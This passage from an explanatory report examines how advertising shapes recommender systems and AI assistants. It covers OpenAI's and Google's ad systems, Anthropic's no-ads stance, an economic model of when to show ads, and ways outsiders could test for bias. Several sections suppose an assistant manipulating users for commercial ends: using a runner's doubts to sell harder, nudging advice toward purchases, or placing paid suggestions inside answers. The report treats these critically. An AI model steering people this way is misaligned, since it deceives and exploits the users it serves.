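Some public broadcasters have tried to build their purpose into the ranking. At Swedish public radio, editors score news items on qualities such as importance and how long they will stay relevant, and software uses those scores to order the stories. A report on a new law can then outrank a more clickable item about a celebrity. This resembles the "worthwhile" term in the earlier ranking example, except that editors, not users, judge the items.

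Using editors' scores again raises the objection about paternalism. The scores also depend on the broadcaster's independence, because a government that controls the budget may want a say in what counts as important. A system without advertisers can still fail to discover that a listener would enjoy astronomy. Public funding removes the commercial reasons to leave such faults in place, but someone still has to notice them and have the staff to fix them.

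### Which harms depend on the payer

Recommender systems use engagement as a measure under every kind of funding, and they all have the faults that come from learning from past behaviour. Netflix's figures fit the earlier argument that funding mainly affects how much it costs to correct those faults. Netflix can give less weight to an all-night binge and lose only a few cents of ad income, provided the member renews.

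Two harms are more closely tied to advertising, because an operator paid by advertisers gains directly from each additional minute people spend on its service and has a reason to identify people who are ready to buy a car or a holiday and sell access to them. Netflix acquired both incentives when it introduced its ad plan. As a shop, Amazon also wants people to buy things, but its visitors usually know that they are shopping.

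Biased ordering is more widespread. It can arise wherever the operator earns more from one item than from another, whether through an ad fee, a higher commission, a discounted royalty or ownership of the product. Subscribers are protected from it only if the operator earns the same whatever they choose. Discovery Mode breaks that condition, even though the service that uses it is funded mainly by its listeners.

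## Advertising in AI assistants

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini what to buy, read or watch, and several companies now sell advertising around the replies. An assistant can do the same job as a shopping site's recommender system, but it learns about the person differently and offers far fewer options.

### One answer instead of a screen

Suppose a runner tells an assistant that her knees ache after long runs, that she can spend $90, and that she doubts expensive shoes make any difference. The assistant suggests one pair, or perhaps three, and explains why they suit her. A shopping site would have to guess her needs from her clicks and would probably never learn about her doubts.

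Narrowing a million options to one takes about twenty halvings, by the same rough count applied earlier to X's feed. If the assistant names three pairs of shoes, the runner makes fewer than two of those halvings herself, and the software does about 92% of the choosing, compared with three quarters in the feed. If it names only one pair, she can accept it, refuse it or ask again.

A user can reply to an assistant's recommendation, which gives her a kind of control that most feeds don't offer. She can ask for something cheaper, or ask why the assistant left out a brand she knows. She has also said what she wants, so the assistant doesn't have to infer her wishes from her past clicks. In these respects, an assistant could serve people's reflective preferences better than a feed does.

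But the conversation would also be valuable to a seller. A feed can only put a shoe at the top of the screen, while an assistant can give reasons for buying it and answer her objections. Her doubt about expensive shoes, which an honest adviser might use to save her money, could help a salesperson choose a more persuasive argument. If the assistant also places the order, it resembles the "electronic butler" that early researchers contrasted with recommender systems.

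### Which assistants carry ads

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). By October 21, it offered them in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The same post says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 83 countries, not 89, and says ChatGPT had 20,000 advertisers in late August.

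Adults on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan, may see ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the more expensive plans as ad-free, along with accounts that appear to belong to people under 18. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

ChatGPT's advertising income is still small for a service of its size. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. That is at most $1 a year for each of its more than one billion weekly users, although many of them had ad-free plans or lived where ads had not yet arrived. The rough estimate for Netflix's ad plan was $24 per subscriber. At a hypothetical price of $20 a month, one ChatGPT subscriber would bring in as much as the ads shown to 240 average users.

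Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational search. In October it extended these ads to certain pharmaceutical products (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*). Its separate Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), has no ads so far.

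Google may introduce ads in Gemini. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describes a job listing for an engineering director to build them. The director's team would develop models that combine clues from several messages to work out when someone might be about to buy something. In December 2025, Google's head of ads had said there were no current plans for ads in Gemini, but by April another executive was open to the idea. After the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the listing, Google changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" but left the description as it was.

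Microsoft has sold ads in its assistant since 2023, when Copilot was still called Bing Chat. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat can influence advertising even if it contains no ads itself. Elon Musk said in August 2025 that he planned to let marketers pay to appear in the suggestions Grok gives users, which would put ads inside the answer, where they are hardest to tell apart from advice.

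Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It argued that people bring Claude personal and open-ended problems, and that advertising would create a reason to steer them towards a purchase or keep them talking. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gives up less revenue by refusing ads than a company with a billion free users would.

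### What the ad system learns from a chat

OpenAI places labeled ads below ChatGPT's response. Since October it has also tested ads that appear while a user waits for an image (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). The company says that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers can't alter or rank its responses, and that the model has no access to an ad unless the user shares it.

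The ad system, however, uses the topic and apparent intent of the current chat, the ad's text, and "context hints" in which advertisers describe the conversations where their products might be relevant. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns before the system runs an auction. In February, OpenAI said it would put the most relevant ad first. Its help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a factor.

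If a user allows personalised ads, the system can also draw on past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories of the user and earlier responses to ads. If the user turns personalisation off, the system relies mainly on the current chat. The runner's current chat already mentions her aching knees, her budget and her doubts. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as personal health and politics, so mentioning her knees might prevent an ad. OpenAI gives advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks, and doesn't share anyone's chats with them.

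*Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports an October policy change that lets information from Gmail, Photos and Drive influence ads in Google's AI Mode when users have connected those services.

Even if the operator of an AI assistant strictly separates answers from ads, it earns more when answers turn to things for sale. Suppose someone says that their kitchen looks dated. The assistant could helpfully suggest repainting the cupboards with paint left over from another room, or buying a new worktop. Suggesting the worktop gives the ad system much more to match ads to, because OpenAI's list of signals includes the model's own responses in the current chat. No advertiser has influenced the answer. But if engineers judged new versions of the model partly by revenue, they could make its advice more commercial without breaking any rule about advertisers.

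### When showing an ad pays

OpenAI and Google have chosen advertising for some of their AI products, and Anthropic has not. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models whether to show an ad as a decision the company makes separately for each question from a user who doesn't subscribe. Showing an ad earns money immediately, while leaving it out makes the user more likely to come back and eventually subscribe.

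The company should show an ad when:

*R* × *P* ≥ β × (*W*₁ − *W*₂)

*R* is the income from the ad if the user reads the answer, and *P* is the chance that they do. *W*₁ is the company's expected future income from this user after an answer without an ad, and *W*₂ is the same after an answer with one. Both account for the chance that the user subscribes. β is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of future income. In words, the ad has to earn more today than the company loses later from fewer visits and subscriptions.

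In this example, the figures are invented, β is close enough to 1 to ignore, and users read 80% of answers. An ad for running shoes pays 5 cents and an ad for a mortgage pays 50 cents. An ordinary user is worth $10 to the company if they stay, and one ad lowers their chance of staying by half a percentage point, which costs the company 5 cents on average.

| Question and user | Ad income now | Future income lost | Better choice |
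|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes, ordinary user | 4 cents | 5 cents | No ad |
| Shoes, user who hardly minds ads | 4 cents | 1 cent | Ad |
| Mortgage, ordinary user | 40 cents | 5 cents | Ad |
| Mortgage, user about to subscribe | 40 cents | 100 cents | No ad |

The third row is a concern because ads pay best next to questions about expensive decisions, where users also have the most to lose from poor advice.

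Zhang and colleagues show that when free answers become more expensive to produce, the company runs fewer ads for users close to subscribing, rather than more to cover the cost. It gains more by moving these users off the free plan, and in the model a good answer without an ad persuades them to subscribe. A higher subscription price also leads the company to show them fewer ads, as long as the price doesn't put them off.

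#### What rivals change

Zhang and colleagues find that competition leads to fewer ads. In their model, the chance that a user reads an answer is:

*P* = exp(*v*) ÷ (exp(*v*) + exp(*v*₀))

Here *v* is the value of the answer to the user and *v*₀ is the value of going elsewhere. With *v* = 1.39 and *v*₀ = 0, *P* is 80%. If a rival improves and *v*₀ rises to 1, *P* falls to 60%, and the expected income from the shoe ad drops from 4 cents to 3.

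That part of the argument is sound, but the researchers also assume that better rivals increase the long-run advantage of answers without ads. Better rivals could arguably reduce it, because a company that expects to lose many of its users whatever it does has less to gain from treating them well and may prefer to take the ad money while they are still there. In the basic version of the model, subscribers also never leave, which makes winning one look safer than it is when people can cancel each month.

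#### A simulated market

The researchers then simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first, but it lost users faster and gained fewer subscribers. One that never showed ads to free users gave up the most early income but ended with the most subscribers. The most profitable policy adjusted to each user and question. A company that began with many ads and stopped later didn't catch up with one that had limited ads from the start.

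These patterns follow from the assumption that ads drive people away, but the simulation can't show how strong that effect is. On Facebook, removing most ads raised time spent by only about 6%. If people using assistants are equally indifferent to ads, many of them belong in the second row of the table, and the model would recommend ads for most of their questions. ChatGPT's users may be more sensitive, since they come with a task, can easily ask a rival the same question, and don't leave a circle of friends behind if they switch.

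The model also assumes that the company either adds an ad or leaves it out. It doesn't include the possibility that advertising gradually changes the advice itself, which critics of funding by advertising would worry about most.

### Agents that choose for their users

An assistant could also counteract the recommender systems that people already use. An agent, which is an assistant that can carry out tasks such as browsing and ordering, could filter a user's feed according to the user's instructions, regardless of what the platform's ranking formula rewarded. For example, it could remove arguments and add posts about astronomy. If that worked, how a platform earned money would matter less to its users.

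In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) are doubtful that AI agents will act for their users. They examine four earlier technologies that were supposed to do so: ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. In their view, the outcome depended less on how capable the software was than on who controlled the systems it ran on, the information it could use and the goals it was given.

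Ad blockers are the closest precedent. Volunteers maintained a public list of rules for recognising ads, which anyone could copy and change, and browser extensions used it to stop ads from loading. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Extensions had to give Chrome a limited number of blocking rules in advance, and could no longer examine each request and decide whether to block it. Google sells more of the advertising that these extensions block than any other company. It didn't ban any ad blocker, and it defended the change on grounds of security and speed.

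Developers disagree about how much blocking ability Chrome users lost. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully in Firefox, which kept the old method. The comparison supports Gamba and colleagues' point, because the same software and public list gave different results depending on who owned the browser.

An agent that rearranges a feed is also limited by which posts it can see. Existing extensions can hide or reorder only the posts that the platform has already sent, not the others it considered. On X, an agent with the same access would choose among 35 posts that the platform had already picked from a larger pool. To see the full pool, it would need to use a service the platform offers or search the site as a person would. Platforms can refuse to offer that service and can try to block an agent's searches.

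The investment advisers illustrate a different danger, that the agent's maker has its own interests. Some firms earned money when they put clients into their own funds. Clients also tended to accept the default. On one platform, people who had previously held only shares stayed at the standard 50%. An agent that picks a user's shoes or videos could have similar defaults, and few people would check them.

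Gamba and colleagues say the rules for agents are now taking shape in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later donated it to a foundation whose governing board consists of companies such as Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anyone can read the standard and propose changes, but organisations representing users have no formal seat, and people harmed by a decision have no way to challenge it. Gamba and colleagues want to change both, and want outsiders to be able to inspect records of what agents do.

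Their four cases can't establish that agents will go the same way. Spam filtering moved to large email companies partly because their software worked better. Outsiders lost their say in the rules, but ordinary users got cleaner inboxes, and many people would accept the same trade-off for their feeds. Agents also have an advantage that ad blockers lacked, because they can operate an ordinary website without special access. But a platform funded by advertising has a strong reason to keep agents out. If an agent reads 500 posts and passes on five, advertisers wouldn't pay for the ads it saw along the way.

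### The case for ads, and how to test it

The companies' best argument for advertising is that it provides access for the many people who can't afford a subscription. An assistant computes each reply anew, which costs much more than showing a stored web page or a list of search results. If, hypothetically, an answer costs a tenth of a cent, a dollar of advertising pays for 1,000 answers, or nearly three a day for a year. OpenAI presents advertising as a way to give free users more, and it lets them choose between ads and lower usage limits, so they can see what they get in exchange for ads. But the limits may also serve to make ads look attractive, and outsiders can't tell how far they reflect actual costs.

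The companies also argue that advertising doesn't have to affect the advice their assistants give. Newspapers have long separated their reporters from the staff who sell advertising space, with mixed success. OpenAI also promises, "We don't optimize for time spent," which bears directly on the case against advertising finance. This promise is more plausible than it would be from the operator of a feed, because a company can earn well from an assistant's short conversation with someone who is about to buy something.

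In March OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, though it gave no figures. This is some evidence that people don't find the ads very annoying, but few dismissals could also mean that people ignore the ads or don't recognise them as ads. The report is little evidence that answers are independent of advertising, because a user who gets slightly biased advice has no unbiased version to compare it with.

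Outsiders could test whether ads influence an assistant's recommendations by putting the same shopping questions to accounts with and without ads and counting how often it recommends each advertiser. If a brand normally appears in 10% of relevant answers, reliably detecting a rise to 12% would take roughly 4,000 answers from each kind of account, which a university or a consumer group could afford to collect.

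Such a test would catch only crude bias. If both kinds of account use the same model, and the need for ad income has influenced how engineers trained it, both will get the same skewed advice. The experiments that hid ads on Facebook had this weakness too. To detect a gradual change, researchers would have to ask each new model the same set of questions. They could record how often the assistant suggests repairing something, borrowing it or doing without, since no advertiser pays for those answers. A decline wouldn't prove that advertising was the cause, but it would be strong evidence if it occurred only at ad-funded companies.

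Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether users notice the advertising. They could show people a conversation and ask them to mark whatever a company had paid for. People should usually spot labelled ads below the answer, but they would probably often miss paid suggestions within it. Those who missed them would resemble the naive users in the earlier model of misleading ads.

The effect on purchases matters most, and only the companies can measure it well. They could show no ads to a random group of free users, much as Facebook has done since 2013, while giving them the same message limits as other free users. People who now choose ChatGPT's ad-free option can't serve as this group, because they selected themselves and get a more restricted service. After some months, the company could compare what people in each group bought, what they paid and whether they were still happy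 with their purchases. If those who saw ads found better products at similar prices, that would be good support for OpenAI's claim that ads help people. If they only bought more and regretted more of it, separate systems and clear labels would not have been enough to protect them.
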